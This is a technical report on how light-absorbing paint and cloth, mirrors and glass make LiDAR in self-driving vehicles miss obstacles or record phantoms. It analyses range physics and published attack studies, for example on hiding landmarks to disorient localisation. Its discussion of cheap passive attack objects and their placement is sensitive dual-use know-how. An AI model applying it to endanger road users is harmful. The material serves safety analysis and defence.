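# How light-absorbing, transparent and reflective objects mislead LiDAR in self-driving vehicles

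## How LiDAR perceives a surface, and what an adversarial object is

A LiDAR (light detection and ranging) sensor on a self-driving vehicle measures distance by sending out short pulses of invisible near-infrared laser light and timing how long each pulse takes to come back from whatever it hits. Light that comes back strongly enough for the sensor to record a distance is called a return, and each return becomes one point in space. A single sensor can collect millions of points per second, as Guesmi and Shafique (2024) note in *Navigating Threats*, a survey of attacks on LiDAR. Together the points form a point cloud, a 3D record of the surroundings that software searches for other cars, pedestrians and obstacles. Unlike a camera, which captures colour and texture but gives only an estimate of depth, LiDAR measures depth directly, by day and by night.

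LiDAR detects surfaces by the light they return to the sensor. Most things on a road have rough surfaces that scatter light in many directions, so some of it reaches the sensor from almost any angle. Black coatings, clear glass, mirrors and standing water return light differently, so an obstacle made of such material can be missing from the point cloud, or points can appear where there is no object. These errors usually happen by accident, but researchers have shown that a person can also cause them deliberately. An adversarial object is a physical object that someone chooses, makes or places to cause a perception error.

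### From a pulse to a point

If a pulse returns after a time τ, the surface is at a distance R = cτ/2, where c is the speed of light and the 2 accounts for the trip out and back. A pulse returns from a surface 100 m away after about 0.67 microseconds. Direct timing of pulses is currently the most popular method, according to Guo's *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* (2025). A newer type of sensor sends a continuous beam whose frequency rises steadily, and calculates the distance from the frequency difference between outgoing and returning light.

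To cover a whole scene, the sensor has to send pulses in many directions. Some models rotate the entire ranging unit, while others keep the laser fixed and steer the beam with moving optics. Flash sensors light up the whole field of view at once, but eye-safety limits leave them little power for any one direction, so their range is short. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025), a study of mirrors and LiDAR, used a roof-mounted research sensor that had 128 vertically stacked beams and rotated ten times a second. Because the beams fan out, the gaps between them widen with distance, and few points land on a distant object even when it reflects well.

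Sunlight and electronics constantly produce a fluctuating signal, or noise, in the receiver, so the circuit registers a return only when the signal rises above a threshold. Guo sets this threshold at five times the noise, while *Lidar Effective Range*, a technical paper from the receiver maker Allegro MicroSystems, gives six to ten times as common practice. At five times, noise alone crosses the threshold in fewer than 3 of every 10 million comparisons. In Guo's example, the receiver makes 400 comparisons while it waits for one pulse. Even if the returning light is so weak that it triggers the circuit only half the time, 99.977% of the distances the receiver records are right. Near the threshold, the sensor therefore often records no distance, but it almost never records a wrong one. Lowering the threshold would detect some dark objects that are otherwise missed, but it would also produce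 more false points from noise, a trade-off that the *Field Guide to Lidar* describes for every sensor of this kind.

One pulse can also hit several surfaces, for instance when the edge of a beam clips a post and the rest continues to a wall. Modern sensors can record up to five returns per pulse, and *Sensor and Sensor Fusion Technology in Autonomous Vehicles* describes a model that reports the strongest return, the last, or both. If the sensor reports only one return, it can miss a pane of glass in front of a bright wall. "Strongest" mode drops the pane's faint return because the wall's is stronger, and "last" mode drops it because the wall's arrives later.

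Most automotive LiDAR units emit at 905 nanometres (nm), some at 865 or 940 nm, and premium units at 1550 nm, according to *Mirage* (2026), a paper on attacks against LiDAR object detection. Eye safety limits a sensor's power and therefore its range, as *Lidar for Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains. The front parts of the eye absorb much of the light at 1550 nm before it reaches the retina, so sensors at that wavelength are allowed to use more energy. However, *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) reports that water absorbs 1550 nm light over 100 times as strongly as 905 nm light. *A Survey on Sensor Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* gives a range of roughly 100 m for early 905 nm units and up to 300 m for 1550 nm units, but that contrast is out of date, since Guesmi and Shafique list 905 nm models rated for 260 and 300 m. More important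 for this report, a surface's reflectivity, the share of light it sends back, has to be measured at the laser's wavelength, because two fabrics that look equally black can differ widely in reflectivity at 905 nm.

### How much light comes back

Suppose the whole beam lands on a matt surface. The laser emits power Pₜ, and the surface sends back a share ρ, its reflectivity. An ideal matt surface spreads this light over the half-space in front of it according to Lambert's cosine law: strongest straight out, weaker towards the sides. If θ is the angle between the beam and the line perpendicular to the surface, the intensity in the sensor's direction is ρPₜ cos θ/π. A receiver lens of area A at distance R catches a fraction of that proportional to A/R². Multiplying gives the range equation:

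Pᵣ = Pₜ · ρ · cos θ · A / (πR²)

Guo's full version also includes factors for losses in the air and in the optics. *FMCW Lidar Beyond Nyquist by Instantaneous Frequency Fitting* (2026) uses the same relation for sensors that sweep their frequency, so dark surfaces weaken their returns too. The distance is squared rather than raised to the fourth power because the outgoing beam delivers all its light to the surface at any distance, and only the scattered light spreads out.

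The maximum range therefore grows with the square root of ρ cos θ. If a sensor can just detect a surface of 80% reflectivity at 200 m, a surface of 5% reflectivity returns a sixteenth as much light and is first detected at 50 m. A car at motorway speed covers that distance in less than two seconds. Tilting the 80% surface by 60 degrees halves its return and cuts its maximum range to about 140 m. Allegro MicroSystems notes that reflectivity and laser energy trade off one for one, so darkening the target has the same effect as dimming the laser by the same factor.

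Manufacturers publish the lowest reflectivity at which a sensor still records a surface at a given range. *Physical LiDAR Simulation in Real-Time Engine* (2022) assumes that this minimum rises in a straight line from zero at the sensor to its value at maximum range. Under the range equation, it rises with the square of the distance. At half the maximum range, a surface therefore needs only a quarter of the reflectivity it would need at the maximum, but the straight line puts the requirement at half. A simulator that uses the straight line will miss some dark surfaces that a real sensor would record.

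The inverse-square law stops holding once the target is smaller than the beam. In *Laser Radar Range Equation Considerations*, Wyman (1969) expressed the received power as proportional to γ/R², where R is the distance to the target and γ is the fraction of the beam that lands on it. For a large target, γ is 1. When the beam is wider than the target in both directions, γ also falls as 1/R², so the received power falls as 1/R⁴. A lamp post is narrower than the beam but taller, so its return falls as 1/R³.

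None of this matters for cars. In Allegro MicroSystems' example, a square target 2.3 m on a side fills the beam out to 2.6 km. But the same beam is 10 cm wide at 100 m, so a post 5 cm thick is too narrow to fill it beyond 50 m. Small objects are hard to detect to begin with, but under the fourth-power law, blackening them shortens their maximum range proportionally less. That range depends on the fourth root of reflectivity, so a sixteenfold loss of light halves it, while the same loss would cut the range for a large surface to a quarter.

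### Four fates of a pulse

When a pulse reaches a surface, the light can scatter back, be absorbed, pass through or reflect in another direction. Each outcome leads to a different kind of error.

| What happens to the light | Typical surfaces | What the sensor records | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| It scatters back | Matt paint, dry asphalt | A point at the correct distance | Few with solid surfaces; fog also scatters light back and can add false points |
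| The surface absorbs it | Dark coatings | Nothing, or a weak return at short range | A missed obstacle |
| It passes through | Clear glass or plastic | A point on whatever stands behind | The pane is missing and its place looks empty |
| It reflects away | Mirrors, polished metal, still water | Nothing, or a point in the wrong place | A missed obstacle, or an apparent object where there is none |

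Most real surfaces do several of these at once. Reflected light is a mix of diffuse reflection, which goes in many directions, and specular reflection, which leaves at the same angle at which it arrived, as from a mirror. Because the laser and the receiver sit side by side, specular light reaches the receiver only if the beam hits the surface at a right angle or the surface is a retroreflector, a material built to send light back to its source. From almost any other angle, a clean mirror returns about as little light to the receiver as a black surface does. *Detection and Mapping of Specular Surfaces Using Multibounce Lidar Returns* (2022) confirms that specular surfaces typically scatter very little light directly back to the receiver, but notes that light that bounces off the mirror and then off something else often returns at high intensity.

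Light that reaches the sensor by an indirect path creates false points, because the sensor calculates each point's position as if the light had travelled in a straight line. If a beam reflects off a mirror to a parked car and returns the same way, the sensor places the car behind the mirror, in the direction the beam was fired. The car's apparent distance is the distance from the sensor to the mirror plus the distance from the mirror to the car. A group of such points forms a phantom, an apparent object with nothing at its location.

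### From points to braking

The driving stack, the chain of software between sensor and vehicle control, usually starts by removing the ground from the point cloud. It often does this by trying many candidate planes and keeping the one that the most points lie on. A clustering step then groups neighbouring points into candidate objects. Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) use both steps in *MirrorGuard*, a method for removing phantoms. Missing returns can cause errors even at this stage, because an object with no points in its middle may be split into two small clusters.

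Learned detectors identify the objects that the points represent. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) describes this process in version 2.0 of Apollo, the driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu. The software used a detailed map to discard points outside the area of interest and sorted the rest into vertical columns. For each column it computed eight features, among them the number of points, their mean and maximum height, and their brightness. From these features, a neural network computed the probability that an obstacle occupied the column and estimates of the obstacle's centre and class. The software grouped columns with a probability above 0.5 into clusters and discarded any cluster with low average confidence or with three points or fewer. It then put a bounding box around each remaining cluster and tracked it from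 frame to frame.

Under the three-point rule, a dark object's box disappears abruptly as its returns thin out. An object with four points can still reach the planner, but one with three cannot. Apollo 2.0 is old, and later detectors work on small 3D cells or directly on the points, but they also need points to detect an object.

Alongside the detector, many stacks keep an occupancy grid, which divides the surroundings into cells and marks each one occupied, free or unknown, regardless of what kind of object is there. *An Analytical Lidar Sensor Model Based on Ray Path Information* (2019) summarises a common approach, which counts the rays that ended in each cell (hits) and the rays that passed through it (misses), and takes the share of hits as the probability that the cell reflects. Cells behind a recorded surface stay unknown, as *Occupancy Grid Mapping without Ray-Casting for High-resolution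 LiDAR Sensors* (2023) explains.

A miss in this sense requires a return from something beyond the cell, because only such a return makes it certain that the pulse crossed the cell. If the pulse never returns, the sensor's record is the same whether the pulse went off into the sky or a black barrier ten metres ahead absorbed it.

Yahia and colleagues write that a beam deflected by a mirror causes the LiDAR to record empty space, but this treats two cases as one. If the mirror turns the beam towards the sky, the sensor records nothing, and the software's designers decide whether the grid cells along the beam are marked free or stay unknown. If the deflected beam hits another surface and comes back, the sensor records a point beyond the mirror, and the grid then contains false evidence that the way to that point is clear. A window has the same effect when the beam passes through it and returns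 from a real wall behind it.

When a LiDAR beam returns nothing, mapping software can mark the space along it as free or unknown, and both choices have drawbacks. If the space is marked free, an obstacle that absorbs the beam appears as open road. Marking it unknown avoids this error, but beams sent into open country also return nothing, and a vehicle that stops for every unknown cell would make little progress. *RTAB-Map as an Open-Source Lidar and Visual SLAM Library* (2024), on mapping software for robots, gives a small example of this trade-off. Maps from a stereo camera had almost no empty cells until the software traced rays through them, and a two-dimensional version of that tracing then erased some real obstacles.

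The planner uses both the grid and the detector's list of objects, so an error in either can affect braking. Bouferroum and colleagues point out that a phantom can stop a vehicle through the grid even when the detector labels it only as "unknown". Designers want this behaviour because it protects against real obstacles that the detector has never learned to recognise, but it also makes the vehicle vulnerable to false points. Yahia and colleagues produced unnecessary braking in a real vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving stack. In Bouferroum and colleagues' simulations, the undefended vehicle stopped for the phantom in every attack run, and when another car was following, that car hit it from behind.

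### Adversarial objects and laser spoofing

Most early research on deceiving LiDAR used active spoofing, in which an attacker's device fires laser pulses into the sensor so that it records points that do not exist, or floods it with light until real objects disappear. *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020) reviews one such attack that made a detector report a vehicle five metres ahead in 75% of attempts. Active spoofing needs precise timing and usually knowledge of the sensor model. Newer sensors vary the timing of their pulses and give them a recognisable pattern, which makes injecting synchronised pulses impractical, according to Bouferroum and colleagues.

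A passive object emits nothing and acts only on the sensor's own pulses. Every false point is therefore a real measurement of one of those pulses, and a check on the pulse pattern will accept it. The materials are cheap. The mirrors in Yahia and colleagues' tests cost around 60 US dollars. However, the attacker gives up some control, because a fixed object produces its effect only from certain positions and the attacker does not set the vehicle's path or speed.

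Attacks also differ in their aim. Modas and colleagues distinguish hiding an object, adding one, and making the software assign the wrong class. Guesmi and Shafique add a fourth aim, called translation, in which the detector places an object in the wrong position, so that its real position appears empty.

The usual formal definition of an adversarial example does not suit optical objects very well. Modas and colleagues define it as an input changed by less than a set limit that still alters a system's decision. This works for a few altered pixels, but a mirror or an absorbing panel may remove every point on an obstacle. That is a large change by any measure of the point cloud, even if a person driving past would notice nothing unusual. For such objects, the definition by purpose and physical placement is more useful.

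The first adversarial objects for LiDAR relied on shape rather than material. In 2019 Cao and colleagues presented LiDAR-Adv, a method that starts with a cube and adjusts its surface until a simulated version of Apollo's detector no longer reports it. The smaller of two sizes went undetected in 32 of 45 combinations of position and orientation, and the larger in 23 of 45. They then 3D-printed an object and drove past it with a LiDAR-equipped car. Apollo missed it in all 36 frames, but it also missed a plain box in 6 of 18, so it was already unreliable at detecting obstacles of that size. Frames from one drive are also not independent trials. The test covered only the perception module. The printed object still returned points, so an occupancy grid might have kept it as an obstacle. Later work cited in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026) includes a 2020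 paper by Tu and colleagues on physically realisable examples and a 2021 paper by Cao and colleagues that extended the idea to systems combining LiDAR with cameras.

Absorbing and reflecting objects need no such optimisation, because ordinary materials already have the effect. Dark car colours can absorb up to 95% of the incoming LiDAR light, according to *Unsettled Topics Concerning Coating Detection by LiDAR in Autonomous Vehicles*, and *A Survey on Sensor Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* describes mirrors that leave a scanner with no range data and produce a faulty map. The sensor cannot distinguish an attacker's mirror from a shop's. In ordinary traffic, a mirror causes an error only if it happens to be at the wrong angle as a vehicle passes, but an attacker can choose the angle and leave the mirror in place for every vehicle that takes the same turn. Accident records are therefore a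 poor guide to the risk of attack, and the success rate of a staged attack is a poor guide to how often the error happens by chance.

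## Light-absorbing paint and cloth

Even a very dark surface reflects some laser light, so a LiDAR sensor will usually detect it once the vehicle is close enough, but that may be too late for the vehicle to stop. The detection distance depends on the surface's reflectivity at the laser's wavelength, which people cannot judge by eye, and on the angle at which the beam hits the surface.

### Detection range and stopping distance

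Suppose a sensor has a rated range of 100 m for a target that reflects 10% of the light, faces the beam and fills it. Because range grows with the square root of reflectivity, the range for any other reflectivity ρ is

R = 100 m × √(ρ / 10%)

A vehicle's stopping distance is d = vt + v²/(2a), where v is its speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. With a delay of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 6 m/s², a car at 50 km/h travels 7 m before it starts to slow and another 16 m while braking, a total of 23 m.

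| Reflectivity of the obstacle | Distance of the first return | Highest speed from which the car can stop in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 m | 114 km/h |
| 5% | 71 m | 95 km/h |
| 1% | 32 m | 60 km/h |
| 0.5% | 22 m | 49 km/h |

At 50 km/h, the 0.5% surface comes into range less than a metre too late for the car to stop, and the car would hit it at about 10 km/h. This calculation allows half a second between the first return and the brakes taking hold. A single return is not yet a detected object, and if the software waits for more points, the car travels another 1.4 m during each extra rotation of a sensor that turns ten times a second. After three extra rotations, the impact speed is 27 km/h.

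The required reflectivity rises steeply with speed. At 50 km/h, an obstacle has to reflect about 0.53% of the light to be detected in time to stop. At 100 km/h, the stopping distance is 78 m and the obstacle has to reflect 6.1%. This sensor would therefore detect a surface of 5% reflectivity in time at 50 km/h but too late at 100 km/h.

Tilt shortens these distances further, and can do so more on glossy bodywork than on a matt surface. *Improvement of Black Car Paint for Enhanced Visibility to LiDAR Systems*, a paper on paint additives, warns that black cars can become invisible to LiDAR at certain orientations.

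### Black to the eye, bright in the near infrared

Black paint looks black because it absorbs visible light, from about 400 to 700 nm. Its absorption at 905 nm is a separate property of the pigment and can differ tenfold between two paints of the same colour.

The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California (LBNL, 2003) measured the absorption strength (K) and scattering strength (S) of a range of pigments, both per millimetre of paint. Lamp black, a form of carbon, has an absorption strength above 300 in both visible and near-infrared light, and it scatters almost nothing. One of the infrared-reflecting blacks absorbs visible light as strongly, but between 700 and 1200 nm its absorption strength is only about 30 and its scattering strength is 200. Infrared light that enters such a paint mostly scatters off the particles and comes back out.

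In the standard two-flux model of paint, the reflectivity of a thick layer depends only on the ratio K/S:

R∞ = 1 + K/S − √((K/S)² + 2K/S)

For the infrared-reflecting black, K/S is 0.15 and the formula gives a reflectance of 58%. LBNL's reflectances are lower, 46% over a white base and 35% over a black one, probably because real coats are thin and the figures average over all the infrared in sunlight, including wavelengths well beyond 1200 nm. Lamp black reflects 4% over either base, about what any smooth surface with a refractive index of 1.5 reflects before the light reaches the pigment. On a glossy finish, this light leaves in the mirror direction, so a sensor that views the panel at an angle would receive less than the 4% suggests. This may be why the orientation of a black car matters so much.

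The difference between the white and the black base also matters for LiDAR, because if a paint lets infrared through, the return depends on whatever lies underneath. *Mirage* states that ordinary visible-black paints transmit in the near infrared, whereas one fibrous coating made for infrared absorption has a reflectivity of at most 0.5% up to 1500 nm. The study added its objects to recorded point clouds digitally, so it did not test these materials. Its claim also cannot hold for all ordinary black paints, because infrared absorption depends on the pigment, and carbon pigments absorb both visible and infrared light.

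The most detailed recent measurements of black materials don't cover the laser's wavelength. In *How Dark is Dark?*, Filip and Vávra (2026) measured six materials, each at 24,488 combinations of lighting and viewing direction: a coating of carbon nanotubes, an ultra-black acrylic paint, a matt spray paint, chalkboard paint, a synthetic pile fabric and black velvet. Their camera covered 380 to 700 nm, and they caution that the materials may behave differently in the near infrared. In visible light, the three paints reflected roughly ten times as much as the nanotube coating and the two fabrics. Yet when 36 people rated computer renderings of the materials under normal lighting, they judged all six fairly dark. If a tenfold difference also held at 905 nm, it would change a sensor's range by a factor of 3.2, though a person looking at the samples would barely notice it.

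Filip and Vávra also found that darkness depends on angle. As the incoming light became shallower, the highlights on the paints grew stronger and the velvet developed a visible sheen, which they attributed to light scattering off its fibres. The pile fabric developed a similar but much weaker sheen. The effect matters for cloth lying flat on a road, because the laser always reaches it at a shallow angle.

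### What paint colour does to the point cloud

Tests on actual sensors suggest that colour alone is a poor guide to how LiDAR will measure a surface. In *Characterization of a RS-LiDAR for 3D Perception*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2017) placed sheets of paper in eight colours about 2.4 m from two 16-beam sensors. Six of the colours, from red to purple, gave similar intensities, while black gave clearly weaker ones than white. Colour hardly changed the measured distance at this range. One sensor placed the black sheet about 2 cm closer than the other colours, and the other sensor's average distances for all eight colours were within 2 mm of each other.

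In the short workshop paper *Demo*, Sabiha, Guo and colleagues (2022) sprayed automotive paint on a sheet of cardboard and a traffic cone and scanned them from a self-driving test car. On the cardboard, 6 m away, jet black lowered the average intensity by only 13% compared with the bare brown cardboard, and the number of points fell from 296 to 291. If intensity is proportional to the returning light, that loss would shorten the detection range by about 7%. Metallic blue raised the intensity by 41%.

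Metallic blue paint had the highest intensity of the published finishes on a flat board, but on the cone at 5 m it had the lowest of the three, below silver and the original orange, which included a reflective strip. When the team moved the cone back to 6 m, the number of points fell to 9 for blue, 25 for silver and 46 for orange. The blue paint likely did worse on the cone because metal flakes reflect in a preferred direction, and most of a cone's surface is angled away from the sensor.

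The experiment shows that paint affects intensity, but it is weak evidence for how much paint affects detection. The orange cone lost 84% of its points when it was moved just over a metre, while the change in distance alone should have removed about 36%. Something other than distance or paint therefore reduced the count, perhaps the software step that cut the object out of the scene. The counts 296, 295 and 291 appear in both the cardboard and the cone results, which may be a copying error. The published cone results also omit jet black.

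### Black paint that LiDAR can record

If the pigment determines how much LiDAR light a surface reflects, manufacturers can choose one that is black only in visible light. Jekal and colleagues made such a paint in 2024, and the American Chemical Society described it that year in *Chemists develop highly reflective black paint to make objects more visible*. The team coated small fragments of glass with a thin layer of titanium dioxide, the usual white pigment, then dissolved the glass with acid, leaving hollow, highly reflective white flakes. A chemical treatment that removes oxygen turned the flakes black but kept them reflective, and they were then mixed into varnish.

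In tests, two commercial sensors, one that steers its beam with a mirror and one that rotates, easily detected the new paint but did not readily detect a conventional carbon-black paint. The Society's account gives no distances or point counts, so it supports the principle, but we cannot tell from it how much earlier a car would brake.

*Synthesis of LiDAR-Detectable True Black Core/Shell Nanomaterial* describes an earlier titanium-dioxide pigment that reflected 28.2% of near-infrared light and still counted as a true black. The sensor in the worked example would first get a return from it at 168 m, compared with 71 m for a surface that reflects 5%. European Coatings, a trade magazine, reports a two-layer black finish that reflects under 5% of visible light but 67.8% at 905 nm and 48.8% at 1550 nm. It reports that the finish gives up to eight times better LiDAR performance than carbon black.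 If "eight times" refers to the strength of the return, the range grows by a factor of 2.8.

Pigments that reflect infrared also keep a car's body cooler in the sun, which gives car makers a second reason to use them. *Dual‐Function Ceramic Pigments for Energy‐Efficient and Secure Autonomous Vehicles* describes ceramic particles designed for both purposes, with a size and refractive index that make them scatter near-infrared light backwards. New paint won't change cars already on the road, tyres or dark clothing, and a person who wants to hide an object from LiDAR will choose a coating that absorbs near-infrared light instead.

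### Absorbing cloth and a vehicle's sense of position

Absorbing material can also cause problems when it doesn't cover an obstacle. Many self-driving vehicles work out their position by fitting the current point cloud to an earlier scan or a stored map, a step called registration. In *DisorientLiDAR*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the landmarks needed for registration are missing.

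Registration looks for the rotation R and the shift t that bring the points pᵢ of one scan onto the matching points qᵢ of the other. It does so by minimising

Σ wᵢ ‖R pᵢ + t − qᵢ‖²

where wᵢ is the confidence in each match. A few distinctive places, such as the corner of a structure, often carry much of the total weight. Without them the algorithm still returns an answer, but it has to build that answer from poorer matches.

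Lao and colleagues first digitally deleted such places from KITTI, a public set of driving recordings made with a 64-beam sensor, and ran three learned registration models on the edited recordings. They counted a registration as correct if it was within 0.3 m and 0.5 degrees of the true alignment.

| Registration model | Correct before deletion | Correct after the most damaging deletions |
|---|---|---|
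| GeoTransformer | 94.4% | 78.9% |
| D3Feat | 72.9% | 56.9% |
| HRegNet | 66.3% | 52.6% |

Deleting the same number of places at random did less harm, so the harm depends on which places are deleted, not just on the loss of points. Even so, most correct registrations stayed correct.

The test on Autoware, the open-source driving stack, used a different method of localisation. Autoware divides its map into cells, describes the points in each cell by a normal distribution, and shifts the live scan until it fits these distributions best, so it does not depend on individual matches. The vehicle carried a 128-beam sensor, and GPS and motion sensors supplied a starting estimate. Lao and colleagues removed six regions from the point cloud at a crossroads, in software rather than with cloth. Compared with an undisturbed run, the position was off by 0.28 m and the heading by 1.82 degrees. The vehicle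 drove some distance before it matched a scan to the map again, and the errors were then 0.5 m and 2.87 degrees. After the vehicle left the affected area, GPS gradually corrected the estimate.

An error of half a metre would take up more than half of the 0.8 m that a 1.9 m wide car has to spare on each side in the middle of a 3.5 m lane. A heading error of 2.87 degrees, if uncorrected, adds 1 m of sideways drift for every 20 m travelled. However, the experiment measured the position estimate, not the path of a car under automatic control. A vehicle that registers several times a second would also have had more chances to recover between the two readings.

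Only the last experiment used real cloth. The team hung black fabric, which absorbs more than 95% of near-infrared light according to its specification, in front of roadside objects and drove past with a 16-beam sensor. The covered areas returned almost no points. With one region hidden, GeoTransformer's position error between two scans rose from 0.13 m to 5.95 m because the model estimated that the vehicle had barely moved. HRegNet's error rose from 1.1 m to 2.3 m, but that model was already performing badly with so few beams.

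The jump to almost 6 m came from a test in which the researchers assumed that GPS was unavailable, used models they had trained on 64-beam data, and picked a pair of scans at which registration was especially vulnerable. They also compared a drive without cloth to a separate drive with it, so some of the difference could come from the second drive itself. A third drive, again without cloth, would have shown how much the error varies between drives anyway. The result establishes that hiding one landmark can cause an already fragile registration to fail, but not how often this would happen in ordinary driving.

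### One road, three materials, five sensors

Lao and colleagues conclude that the weakness affects sensors with 16, 64 and 128 beams alike. However, for the 64- and 128-beam sensors they deleted the points from the data themselves, and it is not known whether cloth would have removed them. Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on this question in *Invisible but Detected*. They laid a mirror sheet, an infrared-cutting window film and an infrared-absorbing cloth flat on a road and scanned each from 1 to 14 m away with sensors 1.73 m above the ground, recording ten frames at each distance.

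For each material, they counted the LiDAR points on it (Pₛ) and on the same area of bare asphalt (P_b). The removal rate, 1 − Pₛ/P_b, is 100% if the material returns no points and 0% if it returns as many as the asphalt.

| Sensor | Mirror sheet | Infrared-cutting film | Absorbing cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 beams, 905 nm, rated to 100 m | 99.8% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| 64 beams, 865 nm, rated to 100 m | 98.3% | 97.2% | Under 10% at most distances |
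| 64 beams, 865 nm, rated to 200 m | 98.2% | 99.2% at 4 m, 93.3% at 10 m | Under 10% at most distances |
| 128 beams, 940 nm, rated to 50 m | 96.5% | About 100% at 5–7 m, often under 50% elsewhere | Under 10% at most distances |
| Moving micro-mirror, 905 nm, rated to 200 m | 99.0% | 88.5% | Low; no average stated |

Percentages without a distance are averages over the distances tested. The mirror sheet worked on every sensor because it reflects light away from the sensor at any wavelength. Its weakest result on the longer-range 64-beam unit, 84% at 13 m, probably came from unevenness in the handmade sheet. The film is specified to block 90% of infrared light. If it let through the remaining 10%, light that crossed it twice would return at a hundredth of its strength, which only some receivers could detect.

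The cloth removed almost everything on one sensor but almost nothing on three others, even though it was the material made to absorb infrared.

This is partly because the removal rate counts points regardless of their brightness, and at short range even very dark cloth can reflect enough light to be detected. The sensor in the worked example, which has a range of 100 m at 10% reflectivity, would detect an upright matt surface 14 m away that reflected only 0.2% of the light. A surface lying flat on the road would have to reflect 1.6%, because the beam hits it at a shallow angle. A cloth that absorbs 98% of the light still reflects 2%, so it could leave every point in place and have a removal rate of zero.

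Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the cloth did not absorb enough of the laser light because the beam struck it at a shallow angle, about 67 degrees from the perpendicular at 4 m and 83 degrees at 14 m. But at 14 m, an ideal matt surface would return only 12% as much light lying flat as standing upright, which should have helped to hide the cloth. The angle could explain the result only if the cloth's reflectivity rose more than eightfold at shallow angles. Fibres that stand up from the fabric and face the beam might cause such a rise. The sheen that Filip and Vávra saw on velvet is consistent with this, though only in visible light. The angle cannot be the full explanation, because the 16-beam sensor did not detect the same cloth in the same position.

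Kobayashi and colleagues suspect that this sensor has a less sensitive receiver or weaker pulses. Two other results are consistent with this explanation. Wang and colleagues had found the same model less sensitive to black paper than a rival. Lao and colleagues used it for their physical test, so they showed cloth working only on the sensor where Kobayashi and colleagues also found that it worked. But the sensors' rated ranges do not fit this explanation. The 128-beam unit is rated for only 50 m and still recorded the cloth, while the 16-beam unit is rated for 100 m and did not. Manufacturers may rate range against targets of different brightness, which would make these figures a poor measure of sensitivity to dark surfaces.

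Wavelength does not fully explain the differences in removal rate either. The three sensors with rates under 10% work at 865 or 940 nm, which would fit a cloth that absorbs best near 905 nm. But the cloth also did poorly against the micro-mirror sensor, which works at 905 nm.

The sensors also differ in where their beams reach the road. The 16-beam sensor's beams are 2 degrees apart, and the lowest points 15 degrees below the horizontal. From a height of 1.73 m, that beam reaches the road 6.5 m away, and only five beams reach it within about 14 m. The sensor's 99.5% is therefore an average over a few distances at the far end of the test, where returns are weakest, while other sensors could also scan the cloth close up.

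The two studies may also have used different fabrics. I think receiver sensitivity is the most likely main cause, with fabric and angle contributing, but nobody has tested one cloth both upright and flat in front of all five sensors and recorded intensities as well as counts. Until someone does, a removal rate for absorbing cloth is known to apply only to the sensor, fabric and position tested.

### The gap behind an absorbing object

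A cloth that returns no light also blocks the laser, so the sensor loses the returns from everything behind the cloth as well. Hiding an object with absorbing material therefore leaves a hole in the point cloud that is larger than the object.

An absorbing panel 1 m wide and 20 m from the sensor leaves a gap 3 m wide in the scan of a wall 60 m away. A sensor that fires a pulse every 0.2 degrees gets no return from about 14 pulses in a row, while the pulses on both sides come back from the wall as usual.

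The gap on the road surface extends away from the sensor because an object hides the road behind it. If the sensor is at height H and an object of height h stands at distance d, the object hides the road from d to dH/(H − h). For a sensor at 1.73 m and a black box 1 m tall at 15 m, the road disappears from 15 m to about 36 m. A flat black patch at the same place hides only the road it covers. A long gap is therefore some evidence of a standing object, but not proof, because a long patch of material that returns no light can leave the same outline. Kobayashi and colleagues used this ambiguity to make some detectors report vehicles that did not exist.

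Software can notice a gap in the returns only where it expects one, and on the road that area is small. The light returning from a matt road falls with the cube of the distance, because the beam meets the surface at an ever shallower angle. The example sensor, mounted at 1.73 m, would stop detecting a road of 10% reflectivity at about 26 m, barely more than the 23 m a car needs to stop from 50 km/h. Real asphalt is rough and may return somewhat more light at shallow angles. Beyond the range at which the sensor detects the road, missing returns are normal and don't indicate an object. Software can notice the gap from farther away if a wall, a hedge or a parked car is behind the object, but it expects no return from open sky.

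A stored map helps because it records what should be there. Lao and colleagues recommend that software check important regions for points that suddenly disappear and raise an alarm if the gap persists. They did not test this check, so its false alarm rate is unknown. It could be high, because a parked lorry also hides landmarks. But the lorry returns points from in front of the missing landmark, so a useful check would look for places where the mapped surface is missing and nothing nearer has returned the pulse.

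## Glass and other transparent obstacles

Unlike an absorbing cloth, a clear pane usually leaves no gap in the scan, because most of the laser light passes through it, scatters off whatever is behind it and returns through it to the sensor. The point cloud then shows everything behind the pane in the right place but omits the pane itself, which is a solid obstacle.

### What a pane does to a pulse

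Light reflects wherever it crosses from one refractive index to another. When it arrives from air at a right angle, the share that a surface of refractive index n reflects is

R = ((n − 1)/(n + 1))²

For ordinary glass, n is about 1.5 and R is 4%. A pane has two faces, so it passes 0.96 × 0.96, or 92%, of the light one way, and 85% survives the trip out and back. The glass maker SCHOTT (2025) plots one-way values of 90 to 94% for a glass it sells for LiDAR covers, which agrees with the calculation. However, a glass maker's representatives told the trade magazine Automotive Industries that standard windscreens block near-infrared light to keep the cabin cool, so a windscreen that looks clear to a driver can pass much less of a LiDAR's light.

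Each face of the glass reflects more light as the beam tilts away from the perpendicular. The values in the table are for unpolarised light and non-absorbing glass, and they include light that bounces between the two faces.

| Angle from the perpendicular | Reflected by each face | Passed one way | Left after the round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4% | 92% | 85% |
| 45° | 5% | 91% | 82% |
| 60° | 9% | 85% | 72% |
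| 75° | 25% | 62% | 38% |

Light reflected from a wall behind a pane crosses the glass twice, but maximum range grows with the square root of the returning light, so the range falls only in proportion to the share of light that gets through in one crossing. A sensor that could detect the wall at 100 m in the open can still detect it at 92 m if the beam hits the pane at a right angle, and at 62 m if the beam is tilted 75 degrees from the perpendicular. The pane also barely changes the wall's measured position. Light travels more slowly in glass, but a 4 mm pane adds only 2 mm to the measured distance.

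These returns from the background cause an occupancy grid to wrongly mark the cells containing the pane as free. In *LiDAR-Based Glass Detection for Improved Occupancy Grid Mapping*, Tibebu, Roche and colleagues (2021) built ordinary grids of rooms with glass walls, which marked both the glass and the area behind it as free.

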